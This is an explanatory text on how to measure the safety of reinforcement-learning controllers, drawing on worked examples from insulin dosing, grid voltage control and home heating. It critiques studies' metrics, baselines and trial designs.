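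CVaR is the better summary when controllers have had different numbers of runs, because it settles towards a fixed value as runs are added, while the peak keeps rising. But it needs enough runs in the tail. With 100 runs, the worst 5% is five runs, and C's CVaR would be about 2 without the one run that had a violation of 40. With 10,000 runs, CVaR would average the worst 500 runs.

A violation of 100 that happens in one run out of 1,000 adds only about 2 to the CVaR of the worst 5% of runs, so a tester worried about such rare violations should use a smaller percentage and more runs.

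### Searching for failures

When violations are too rare to show up in random runs, testers can give a solver the network and a description of an unsafe decision, and have it search for an input that leads to one. Marzari and colleagues recommend this for debugging because it gives the engineer a concrete case to study. If a complete solver finds no such input, none exists in the region searched. But the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network, and the solver may find an input that the robot could never encounter. Replaying the case in a simulator helps to settle whether it matters.

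Another way is to train an opponent, a second controller that disturbs the robot and tries to make it break its limits or fail at its task, as Rao and colleagues did. This requires only a simulator, so it works on larger robots than exact verification can handle. But how convincing a clean result is depends on the opponent, because a better-trained one might have succeeded.

Neither search shows how often a failure would happen in use. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that finding one violation with a solver does not reveal whether the controller violates the property almost always or only in extremely rare cases. To estimate a frequency, the tester also has to know how common the dangerous conditions are. If strong gusts occur on 1% of trips and a boat hits something in 5% of its runs with gusts, collisions in gusts happen on 0.05% of trips.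 Random testing would need about 2,000 runs on average to see one such collision, while testing only in gusts would need about 20.

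## Insulin dosing: from the training patient to unseen patients

People with diabetes can't properly regulate their blood sugar (glucose), and many of them inject insulin, a hormone that lowers it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over years. Too much can lower glucose so far that the patient loses consciousness within hours. A dosing controller therefore has to keep glucose between a lower and an upper limit. It also has to work on patients it wasn't trained on. They differ from the training patient much as an altered robot differs from the original, but no sensor measures the differences.

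### Glucose measures and their targets

A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor worn on the skin that takes a reading every few minutes. Time in range is the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and time below range is the share below 70. According to the review *Time in range*, studies used so many different ranges before a 2017 consensus that nobody could compare them. Specialists then agreed on targets in 2019, which *What is Glycaemic Variability and which Pharmacological Treatment Options are Effective?* lists together:

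| Glucose | Target share of the day | In hours and minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | more than 70% | more than 16 h 48 min |
| Below 70 | less than 4% | less than 58 min |
| Below 54 | less than 1% | less than 14 min |
| Above 180 | less than 25% | less than 6 h |
| Above 250 | less than 5% | less than 1 h 12 min |

The targets allow far more time above the range than below it, but time in range alone doesn't show whether a patient spends the rest of the day with high or low glucose. A patient who spends 76% of the day in range and 24% above it meets the first, second and fourth targets, but if that 24% were below the range, the patient would have low glucose for almost six hours a day. The limit on time below 70 is only 1% for frail patients, so the same controller can be acceptable for one patient and not for another.

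The coefficient of variation (CV) measures how much glucose swings. It is the standard deviation of the readings divided by their mean, and *Expert Panel Recommendations for Use of Standardized Glucose Reporting System* gives a target of 36% or less. A CV above 36% predicts a high probability of a severe low within six months. *How to Measure Glycemic Variability?* explains that the same swing gives a higher CV when the mean is lower. For example, a standard deviation of 45 mg/dL gives a CV of 28% at a mean of 160 mg/dL but 37.5% at a mean of 120 mg/dL, where swings are more likely to cause a low.

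Glucose can be steady but far too high, so a low CV does not prove good control. In *Continuous glucose monitoring assessment of metabolic control in east African children*, a study of children and young adults with type 1 diabetes, nine of the 13 patients with a CV below 36% had a mean glucose of 315 to 418 mg/dL.

The risk index combines highs and lows in one number. For a reading $G$ in mg/dL,

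$$r = 10\,f(G)^2, \qquad f(G) = 1.509\left[(\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\right]$$

and a patient's score is the average of $r$ over all readings. At 54 mg/dL, $(\ln 54)^{1.084}$ is about 4.481. Subtracting 5.381 gives −0.900, multiplying by 1.509 gives −1.359, and ten times the square of that is 18.5.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Risk index |
|---|---|
| 54 | 18.5 |
| 70 | 7.8 |
| 112.5 | 0 |
| 180 | 7.7 |
| 250 | 22.4 |

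The risk index is almost the same at 70 and 180 mg/dL, the two ends of the target range, although 180 is much further from the point of zero risk. The index climbs steeply below the range, where a drop of 16 mg/dL, from 70 to 54, adds as much risk as a rise of about 52 mg/dL, from 180 to 232.

However, the index gives less weight to low readings than the consensus targets do. It assigns a higher risk score to 250 mg/dL than to 54, while the targets allow five times as much time above 250 as below 54. A controller could therefore improve its average risk index by replacing very high readings with dangerously low ones, so testers should also report time below range.

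### One training patient, nine new ones

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measured how well controllers trained on one patient work on others. The simulator covers type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes no insulin, and type 2, in which it makes some but responds poorly to it. It has three treatment groups (type 1 with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one), each divided into children, adolescents and adults, which makes nine groups of ten virtual patients.

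Every five minutes, the controller receives 14 numbers, including the glucose reading and its trend, the insulin still active in the body and the time until the next meal. It can then recommend a dose of insulin, a meal, both or neither. Even a controller without a shield has some protection, because the simulator blocks some recommendations, such as insulin when the reading is below 70 or a second dose within an hour of the first.

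Kwon and colleagues tested eight safe learning algorithms with three random seeds each. They trained every controller on a single patient, number 1 in its group, in one-day episodes. They then froze the controller and ran it for seven days on patients 2 to 10. The table shows averages over all groups.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
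|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

The first seven algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as example limits for safe control. All seven algorithms met both limits on the training patients, but none met either on unseen patients.

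PCPO's controllers performed poorly on the patients they had trained on and only slightly better on unseen patients, so the near-zero gap between the two is not evidence of robustness. Ranking the algorithms by the size of this gap would put PCPO, the worst of them, first, so a report should give performance on both groups of patients as well as the difference.

The other seven would still meet the consensus target of 70% time in range on unseen patients, but their rates of low glucose look much worse. On unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, the seven algorithms had "hypo events", meaning readings below 70 mg/dL, at rates of 7.8% to 13.4%. If these are shares of time, they are about two to three times the 4% target. The comparison is approximate because the paper doesn't define the rates precisely, and for CPO the lows, the highs and the time in range add up to only 94.5%.

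Both the patient and the length of the episode changed between training and deployment, so a drop in performance could come from an unfamiliar patient or from errors that build up over a week. An appendix indicates that the results for the training patients also come from seven-day runs. If so, the columns in the table differ only in the patient, and the study doesn't show how much the longer episode matters. To measure that, a tester would have to run the same controller on the same patient for one day and for seven.

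The gap could also arise because patient 1 is easier to control than the others. A second controller trained and tested on patient 5, for example, would show how well that patient can be controlled. The loss from using the controller trained on patient 1 would then be the difference between the two controllers' results on patient 5.

As with the altered robots, the average can hide a single failure. If eight patients spent 85% of their time in range and a ninth spent 10%, the average would be 76.7%, the same as CPO's result.

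### Why the study doesn't score reward and cost

Kwon and colleagues judged the controllers by clinical outcomes because they had designed the reward and cost to guide learning. Most of the reward is the predicted reduction in risk, which a simplified model calculates by forecasting the next two hours with and without the recommended action. The controller also receives a small bonus for doing nothing while glucose is in range and a small penalty for each meal or dose. A higher total reward may therefore reflect fewer injections rather than better glucose control.

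The cost is closer to a safety measure, but its weights are also design choices. With steady glucose, a reading 16 mg/dL below the range adds 7.5 times as much to the cost as one 16 mg/dL above it. If the controller recommends a meal while glucose is in range, the simulator calculates the cost as if the controller had taken no action, so that sensible meals don't count against it. The training cost can therefore understate the harm to the patient from a meal that later pushes glucose too high.

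Kwon and colleagues checked that the training signals and the clinical measures broadly agree. Controllers with higher rewards had more time in range, and those with lower costs had a lower risk index. This supports using the signals for training, but signals that agree with the clinical measures across many controllers may still rank two similar ones incorrectly. Doctors can also compare time in range with a published target, while raw rewards have no such target.

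### A shield that forecasts glucose

To reduce the gap without retraining, Kwon and colleagues added a safety filter that predicts the effect of each dose. It works as follows:

1. It takes the insulin doses that the controller is most likely to choose and pairs each with every meal size.
2. A neural network forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair, up to two hours ahead. It adapts to the patient by fitting a small set of weights to recent readings.
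3. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, the shield makes that action much less likely, though not impossible.
4. If glucose is already below 60, the shield pushes the controller towards a snack of carbohydrate and away from insulin.

The forecasting check is turned off when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in that range made it recommend too many snacks. Another rule discourages all but the smallest doses when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

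The next table shows how the shield changed the results on unseen patients. Changes in time in range and CV are in percentage points.

| Patients | Algorithm | Time in range | Risk index | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | CPO | +4.7 | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| | PPO-Lag | +8.1 | −1.8 | −3.2 |
| Type 2, pump | CPO | +13.5 | −2.8 | −6.7 |
| | PPO-Lag | +14.2 | −2.4 | −5.5 |
| Type 2, no pump | CPO | +5.2 | −1.2 | −2.8 |
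| | PPO-Lag | +4.5 | −1.1 | +4.4 |
| | TRPO-Lag | +0.7 | −0.8 | +5.5 |

The gains of 13 to 14 points in the paper's abstract apply only to type 2 patients with a pump. Without a pump, PPO-Lag's time in range and risk index improved, but its CV rose to 33.3%, closer to the 36% limit. TRPO-Lag's time in range also improved, but by less than one point, while its CV rose from 30.9% to 36.4%, over the limit.

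Kwon and colleagues think rescue snacks probably caused the rise in CV. A snack makes glucose jump, which raises the CV but gets the patient out of danger. The drop in PPO-Lag's rate of lows, from 17.4% to 9.4%, fits this explanation. But CPO's lows fell by a similar amount in the same patients while its CV went down, so lows can fall without larger swings. Counting the snacks would help settle the question.

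CRPO had the largest improvement without a pump, with 11.8 points more time in range. Its results have a spread of exactly 0.00 across what should be three seeds, which suggests they come from only one seed.

The shield's benefit also depends on the controller. The shield can only reweight actions that the controller proposes, so it hardly helped PCPO, whose time in range stayed at about 35% in type 1 patients.

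### How reliable the forecast is

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for the shield. The lower threshold of 80 mg/dL is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70. If there is at least a 95% probability, for example, that the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL during the forecast period, then an action that passes the check has at least the same probability of keeping glucose at or above 70 mg/dL.

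The margin is roughly twice the forecasting model's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in the main accuracy test. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1. With errors that large, the condition for the guarantee is unlikely to hold for the children. Adapting the model to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10%. The shield may still help, but the evidence for that comes from the test runs rather than the proof.

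The main tests also assume that patients follow every recommendation the simulator accepts. When simulated patients followed only half of them instead of all, time in range with the shield fell from 84.4% to 80.7% for PPO-Lag and from 86.2% to 76.5% for CRPO. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Kwon and colleagues tried four penalty strengths for each algorithm and compliance level and reported the one with the highest time in range.

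### How fixed rules made glucose swing

For comparison, Kwon and colleagues built a simpler shield with fixed rules. If glucose is below 70 mg/dL, the shield forces the patient to eat and blocks insulin. If glucose is above 250, it forces a correction dose unless at least 2 units of insulin are still active. If glucose is below 100 and falling, it blocks insulin.

Each rule looks sensible on its own, but together they can form a cycle. A large correction dose brings high glucose down too far, because insulin keeps working long after the injection. The shield then forces a meal and blocks insulin, which sends glucose back up, and another correction follows. These are the results for type 1 patients the controllers had not trained on:

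| Algorithm | Shield | Time in range | Lows | Highs | CV | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 27.6% | 4.8 |
| | Fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 36.4% | 6.0 |
| | Forecast | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 24.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lag | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 31.8% | 5.5 |
| | Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 39.8% | 9.4 |
| | Forecast | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 28.7% | 3.9 |

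(These figures come from the paper's appendix and differ slightly from those in its main text, where PPO-Lag gained 8.1 points of time in range and not 7.1.)

For CPO, the fixed rules gave the fewest lows and slightly more time in range than no shield. But the CV and the risk index show that glucose also swung much more and was often too high. A tester who looked only at lows and time in range would miss this and conclude that the rules had made the controller safer. The trade might still be worth it for some patients, such as someone who lives alone and has fainted from low glucose before, because lows fell from 12.4% to 1.8%.

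Lows became much rarer while highs became much more common, which suggests that the forced meals and blocked insulin are the most harmful part of the cycle. If excessive correction doses were the main problem, lows should have become more common.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of forecasting. The fixed rules force a meal at 70 mg/dL, while the forecasting shield forces one only at 60. The forecasting shield also discourages larger doses while glucose is in range, which the fixed rules don't do. Fixed rules with the shield's thresholds and dose cap would be a fairer baseline.

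### Trials with patients

Researchers have also tested reinforcement learning for insulin on people, in small, closely supervised trials. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a dosing system on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in China. The system learned a model of how patients respond to insulin from these records and used it as a simulator. It also learned to imitate doctors' prescriptions so that its doses would stay within a reasonable range.

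Before the trial, Wang and colleagues compared the system's doses with those of an expert panel. Its average error was 1.18 units of insulin, between those of senior doctors (0.95) and doctors with four to seven years of experience (1.27). In 81.4% of 226 cases, the system changed the dose in the same direction as the panel and came within 20% of the panel's dose. In the other 42, the difference was larger or the dose changed in a different direction from the panel's. Neither measure shows how many of those doses were too high, which is more dangerous than too low.

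The trial itself had 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lasted five days. These are the results for the first and last 24 hours:

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| CV | 27.7% | 22.6% |

Time in range rose by 24 points with almost no change in lows, and no patient had a severe low. These are good measures to report together because they rule out the possibility that the system simply lowered everyone's glucose, causing more lows. But there was no control group, and some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, because hospital patients eat regular meals and have doctors adjusting their insulin every day. The doctors also rejected about 10% of the recommendations, so the results describe the system and its supervisors together,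 just as testing a robot behind a safety filter measures the robot and the filter together.

Another trial concerned type 1 diabetes outside hospital. In *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*, Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024) tested a system that learns how much each person should increase their insulin for fatty meals and reduce it for exercise after eating. The registry entry, *A Learning Algorithm for MDI Individuals With Type 1 Diabetes*, gives an enrolment of 15. According to the listing on trials.co, participants used the system for four months, and a main outcome was the rise in glucose, added up over the five hours after a meal, in the last month compared with the first. This design suits a controller that keeps learning, but it also has no control group, and people may get better at managing their meals over four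 months without the algorithm's help.

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, tested a related tool in a randomised trial. They assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes either to a machine-learning system or to a control group treated by senior doctors for five days. They don't describe the system as reinforcement learning. Time in range was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 points, so the trial doesn't show that the system was better, but it does rule out a disadvantage of 6 points, the limit Ying and colleagues had set. Time between 54 and 70 mg/dL was 3.3% with the system and 3.1% with the doctors, and the CV was 31.2% and 30.4% respectively. Doctors reviewed each of the system's recommendations here too, and accepted 752 of 760.

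No patient in either group had a severe low, which the trial defined as a reading below 40 mg/dL or an episode in which the patient needed help. With 75 patients assigned to the system, the formula for clean test runs gives an upper bound of about 4% for the share of patients who would have a severe low during five days of treatment. For the 16 patients in Wang and colleagues' trial, which used a similar definition, the bound is 17%.

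## Voltage control in local power grids: when a test is too easy to show a difference

In the insulin trials, the absence of severe lows proved little because so few patients took part. A clean record also proves little when nothing would have gone wrong without the controller. This happened in a 2026 test of controllers for local power grids, where doing nothing also gave a perfect record.

### Solar panels, voltage and losses

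A local (distribution) grid carries electricity from a substation to homes and businesses. Engineers call each connection point a bus and give its voltage "per unit", as a fraction of the nominal value. A common target is to keep every bus between 0.95 and 1.05. On sunny afternoons, solar panels can feed in more power than the neighbourhood uses, which raises the voltage. In the evening, heavy demand lowers it.

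The inverter that connects a solar panel to the grid can counteract both by injecting or absorbing reactive power. This power flows back and forth without doing useful work, but it shifts the voltage. It also adds to the current in the lines, so it can increase the energy they lose as heat.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, illustrate the conflict with a grid of only two buses. If the first is at 1 per unit and the second draws active power $p$ and reactive power $q$ through a line with resistance $r$ and reactance $x$, then approximately

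$$v \approx 1 - (r\,p + x\,q), \qquad \text{loss} \approx r\,(p^2 + q^2).$$

Take some invented numbers, $r = 0.06$ and $x = 0.03$, for a sunny afternoon when the second bus exports one unit of power, so that $p = -1$:

| Reactive power absorbed | Voltage | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 0.060 |
| 0.33 | 1.05 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.300 |

Bringing the voltage back to the edge of the band raises the loss by 11%, while bringing it to nominal makes the loss five times as large. In the evening, correcting the voltage can also reduce the loss. If appliances draw reactive power and the inverter supplies it locally, $q$ falls towards zero, which raises the voltage and cuts the loss.

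### Controllable rate and share of buses out of band

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark from three simulated networks with 33, 141 and 322 buses. In these networks, 6, 22 and 38 inverters respectively act as separate learning controllers. The benchmark uses three years of real demand and solar data in three-minute steps. They reported power loss and the controllable rate, which is the share of steps on which every bus is within the voltage band.

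Qu, Ma and Wu (2024), in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control*, added further measures on the same benchmark:

- The share of buses out of band is calculated at each step and averaged over the episode.
- The voltage rise deviation takes the highest bus voltage at each step, counts only the part above 1.05, and averages over steps. The voltage drop deviation does the same below 0.95.
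- The average reactive power per inverter stands in for power loss, which an operator can't calculate without an exact model of the grid.

The rise and drop deviations are averages over time, so they can hide a short, severe peak, as can the mean distance of violation in the power-plant study.

Suppose a network has 100 buses and a test lasts ten steps. Under controller E, the same bus is at 1.06 on every step and all the others stay within limits. Under controller F, 50 buses are at 1.06 on one step, and all buses are within limits on the other nine.

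| Measure | E | F | Better controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable rate | 0% | 90% | F |
| Share of buses out of band | 1% | 5% | E |
| Voltage rise deviation | 0.010 | 0.001 | F |
| Time out of band for the worst-served bus | 100% | 10% | F |

If one bus out of 100 is always outside its voltage limits, the controllable rate is zero. That rate may make controller E look worse than it is, because an engineer might fix the problem by adjusting a single transformer. But the share of buses outside their limits is only 1%, which makes E look almost perfect even though one customer never gets a proper supply.

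Qu and colleagues found that on the 322-bus network, the algorithms COMA and MADDPG ended with similar controllable rates, but COMA had more buses out of band. Ranking algorithms by reactive power also sometimes gave a different order than ranking them by actual power loss. On the 33-bus network, for example, Qu and colleagues' own method used more reactive power than COMA during part of training but had lower losses.

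The controllable rate also tends to fall as a network grows, because with more buses it is more likely that at least one is out of band. If every bus were in band 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the rate would be about 97% for 32 buses and 73% for 321. Real voltages rise and fall together, so the effect is smaller, but a rate of 90% on a large network may still reflect better control than 95% on a small one. The share of buses out of band doesn't have this problem. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of two safety costs for a controller that switches lines in a transmission grid.

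### What grid standards allow

Wang and colleagues chose voltage control as a test problem partly because it tolerates errors fairly well, while Qu and colleagues warn that large voltage deviations can damage equipment or cause a collapse. These claims can both be true because the harm depends on the size and duration of a deviation, and grid standards limit both.

The American standard ANSI C84.1 sets a normal range of within 5% of the nominal voltage at the customer's connection, and a wider range, from about 8% below to 6% above, for limited and infrequent excursions. The European standard EN 50160 uses ten-minute averages. For low-voltage customers, it has long required 95% of the averages in a week to be within 10% of nominal and all of them to be between 15% below and 10% above. The remaining 5% of averages cover 8.4 hours a week, which could all fall on the same day.

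For larger deviations, the limits are in seconds. Under IEEE 1547-2018, a standard for connecting solar inverters and similar equipment, an inverter must disconnect within 0.16 seconds if the voltage reaches 1.2 times nominal. At 1.1 times nominal, the default limit is 2 or 13 seconds, depending on the inverter's category.

The controllable rate can't show whether a grid meets rules like these. A rate of 90% could mean that one customer is out of band 10% of the time, or that ten customers are each out of band 1% of the time, at different moments. Under a rule that requires each customer's voltage to be in band 95% of the time, only the first case would fail. To check compliance, a tester needs a separate record for each bus, averaged over the interval in the standard. A simulation with steps of several minutes can't check limits measured in seconds.

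### A test that doing nothing passes

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark with five power-system tasks. In one, four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads (customers who can reduce or postpone their demand) work together to cut losses on a 141-bus network. The voltage band is 0.94 to 1.06, and an episode is one day of 48 half-hour steps.

Pan and colleagues compared three learned controllers, all trained with versions of the IPPO algorithm, with two simple alternatives. Two of the learned controllers had a fixed penalty for voltage violations in the reward, one twice as large as the other, and the third used a Lagrange multiplier. The first alternative was droop control, a rule that sets each device's reactive power according to the voltage at its own bus. The second was no control, with the devices left idle.

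The next table gives averages over five seeds, with 30 test days per seed. The "higher demand" and "narrower band" (0.96 to 1.04) tests were stress tests.

| Method | Loss (MW) | Violating steps per day, ordinary test | Higher demand | Narrower band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.2052 | 0 | 0.93 | 8.73 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.2051 | 0.0067 | 0.83 | 7.94 |
| Droop control | 0.2031 | 0 | 0.33 | 5.97 |
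| Fixed penalty | 0.1974 | 0 | 0.23 | 4.91 |
| Doubled penalty | 0.1974 | 0 | 0.23 | 4.91 |

In the ordinary test, the only violation in the column is one half-hour step in 150 days, under the controller with the multiplier. A report on the fixed-penalty controller alone could correctly have given its violation count as zero, and readers would probably have credited the controller. But the row for no control also shows zero violations, so the network stayed within its limits without help.

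Any such test should include a do-nothing baseline, which takes almost no effort to run. If that baseline has no violations, the test can show whether a controller does harm but not whether it prevents violations. A simple rule such as droop control is a useful second baseline, because a learned controller that beats doing nothing may still not be worth installing. Wang and colleagues found that their learned controllers did not clearly outperform droop control. In one winter test on the 322-bus network, the learned controller adjusted reactive power in the wrong direction, which increased both losses and voltage deviation.

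The narrower band reveals a difference between the methods. The network was out of band for about 4.4 hours a day without control, 4.0 hours with the multiplier and 2.5 hours with a fixed penalty. The controllers were frozen and acted exactly as before, so only the scoring changed. Anyone who has recorded the voltages can repeat this stress test with any band, whereas perturbation sweeps like those on the simulated robots need new runs.

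Even the stress tests challenged only the lower voltage limit. The highest voltage never exceeded 1.000, even in another test with twice the solar capacity, so the results give no evidence about high voltages. By contrast, on the 322-bus network used by Qu and colleagues, voltage drops were close to zero for every method and only the rises differed. They had tried to avoid easy tests by making each one last 24 hours, since a run from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. includes very little solar power. Reporting rises and drops separately shows which limit a test has challenged.

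### Why the constrained learner did worse

Although the Lagrange multiplier is meant to enforce constraints, the controller trained with it had more violations in the stress tests than the fixed-penalty controllers or droop control. The most likely reason is that voltages almost never left the band used in training, so there was hardly anything to penalise. This would also explain why doubling the fixed penalty made no visible difference.

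The controllers would then have learned mostly from the losses. On a network where the only voltage problem is low voltage, supplying reactive power locally can both cut losses and raise the voltage. The fixed-penalty controllers did this and lowered losses by 3.8%. The controller with the multiplier used its devices less, and its losses were statistically indistinguishable from those without control. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the controller keeping its costs near their budget. Those costs also included line overloads and device limits, so it may have used its devices less for reasons unrelated to voltage.

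The comparison puts the multiplier at a slight disadvantage, because almost all the steps that count as violations under the narrower band were allowed in training. The last column therefore measures how much room each controller left above the old limit, and a controller retrained with the new limit might do better.

A second task gave a similar result on ordinary data. A controller manages six flexible loads on a 33-bus network, where an average of 0.207 buses per step are outside the voltage limits without control. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, reduced this to 0.0003 with a reward based only on losses. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and a violation budget of zero reached 0.017, about 50 times as many. Pan and colleagues explain that once violations become rare, there is too little information to guide the multiplier.

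PPO's result looks less impressive when the cuts to customer demand are considered. PPO cut about 17 megawatt-hours of demand a day, which was never supplied later, and postponed another 11, while losses fell by only about 1 megawatt-hour. Neither the losses nor the voltage violations include the unserved demand, so a report on this task needs it as a third measure.

The multiplier did much better in a third task, where saving money conflicted with staying safe. The controller in this task decides which of 54 generators to run on a transmission grid, and cheap choices overload the lines.

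| Method | Cost per day | Steps with an overloaded line | Steps with too little reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | £1.58 million | 35.5% | 7.3% |
| PPO with multiplier | £3.50 million | 5.9% | 0% |
| All generators on | £4.34 million | 3.5% | 0% |

The multiplier cut the overload rate by a factor of six and the total amount of overload per episode by a factor of about 140, from 247.67 to 1.76. Reporting only the rate would greatly understate the improvement. Leaving every generator on still caused the fewest overloads, but at the highest cost.

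### A simulated human adviser

Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, report frequency and depth side by side. Their controller operates capacitors, which supply reactive power, and batteries on a small network with 13 buses and a band of 0.95 to 1.05. The "human" is a software module that imitates a grid operator. During training, it works as follows:

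1. It calculates the voltages that the controller's proposed action would cause.
2. If any voltage would leave the band, it tries switching a capacitor, then changes the batteries' reactive power, and finally their active power.
3. The network receives the corrected action, and the controller learns from both the rejected action and the correction.

Akter and Nazaripouya switched the module off for the final test, so the results are for the controller alone. The test had 50 episodes of 24 steps each. SAC is the learning algorithm from the cart-pole tests. The violation rate is the share of individual voltage readings that are out of band, and each bus has up to three readings.

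| Method | Power loss (kW) | Violation rate | Maximum deviation from nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.03 | 2.825% | 0.0751 |
| SAC | 5.02 | 0.487% | 0.0576 |
| SAC with multiplier | 5.40 | 0.406% | 0.0605 |
| Training with rule-based corrections | 5.55 | 0.364% | 0.0565 |
| Simulated human and multiplier | 4.41 | 0% | 0.0489 |

The last controller is best on all three measures. The table is also useful for comparing the others, because it shows that adding a multiplier to SAC made violations about a sixth rarer but the worst one 38% larger. The peak violation, which is the maximum deviation minus the permitted 0.05, rose from 0.0076 for SAC to 0.0105 with the multiplier.

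The differences in violation frequency are small. The printed percentages correspond to whole numbers of violations if each step has 38 readings, or 45,600 in total. On that assumption, SAC had 222 readings out of band and SAC with the multiplier had 185. Neighbouring readings tend to go out of band together, so a few bad hours could account for the gap. The violation rate also puts only loose limits on the controllable rate. SAC's 222 violations could fall in as few as six steps or as many as 222, so its controllable rate could be anywhere between 81.5% and 99.5%.

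During training, Akter and Nazaripouya also recorded the average deviation, which is the mean distance of all voltages from 1.0. SAC and SAC with the multiplier had the lowest averages, while the controller with the simulated human had a higher average but almost no violations. The two measures can rank controllers differently because the average deviation includes harmless movements inside the band and the violation rate does not. Ten readings of 1.04 have an average deviation of 0.04 and no violations, while nine readings of 1.00 and one of 1.07 have an average deviation of only 0.007 but a violation rate of 10%. Keeping the average deviation low can also be wasteful, as in the two-bus example, where returning the voltage to nominal multiplied the loss by five.

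The zero in the last row comes from 50 episodes, so by the formula for clean test runs, up to about one episode in 17 could still contain a violation. The largest deviation was only 0.0011 below the limit, so a slightly sunnier day or heavier load might have pushed it over. The other controllers' violations show that the test can reveal differences between methods, but those controllers may have caused some of the violations themselves. The table has no row for the network without control. Running the same 50 episodes without operating the capacitors and batteries would show how many violations there were to prevent.

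## Home heating and cooling: energy savings and comfort in occupied buildings

The easiest way to cut a heating bill is to let the house get colder. A house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, so when it is 0 °C outside, keeping the rooms at 19 °C instead of 20 °C reduces heat loss by about 5%. Anyone can do that with an ordinary thermostat. An energy saving means little unless the tester also reports how comfortable the house was on the same days.

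### Degree-hours

The degree-hour combines how far the temperature strays from a comfort range with how long it stays there. If the range runs from $T_{\text{low}}$ to $T_{\text{high}}$, the discomfort over a period is

$$D = \int \left[\max(0,\; T_{\text{low}} - T) + \max(0,\; T - T_{\text{high}})\right] dt$$

with time in hours. This is summed excess applied to both ends of a range, and it has the same weakness. Suppose the range starts at 20 °C and two houses each have one cold spell in a day:

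| Measure | 19 °C for ten hours | 15 °C for two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Degree-hours | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the day out of range | 42% | 8% |
| Largest deviation | 1 °C | 5 °C |

People in the first house can put on a sweater, but the temperature in the second could be dangerous for a baby or a frail person. Degree-hours are the same for both houses, and the second looks better when measured by the share of time out of range, so a report also needs to include the largest deviation.

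Some studies measure discomfort only by counting hours. *Evaluating the effectiveness, reliability and efficiency of a multi-objective sequential optimization approach* (2025) counts the occupied hours in which the "predicted mean vote" is above 0.5 or below −0.5. This vote is a formula's estimate of how people would rate the room on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). A related formula converts it into the predicted percentage of dissatisfied people (PPD), which is never below 5% and is about 10% at a vote of ±0.5. Counting only occupied hours is sensible because an empty house can be cold without making anyone uncomfortable, but the count treats a slightly cool hour the same as a freezing one. The simulator *CityLearn v2* (2024) reports the share of time outside a comfort band, separately for cold and heat, along with statistics on the size of the deviations, which would distinguish a slightly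 cool house from a freezing one.

### The BOPTEST indicators

BOPTEST is a set of simulated buildings on which researchers can compare controllers under the same conditions. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) uses one of them as a test case, a house for five people with a heat pump and underfloor heating. BOPTEST calculates the performance indicators itself, so every team uses the same definitions.

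Its discomfort indicator, measured in degree-hours, integrates the deviation from the comfort range over time and averages the result over all zones (rooms or groups of rooms), according to the International Building Performance Simulation Association's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation*. The other core indicators in *Design Requirements and Guide* are energy use, operating cost, carbon dioxide emissions, indoor air quality, computing time, and peak demand for electricity, gas and district heating.

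Averaging over zones can hide one cold bedroom, just as averaging over patients can hide one whose condition is badly controlled. The core list of indicators also omits the largest deviation and the share of time out of range, although IBPSA allows testers to add indicators.

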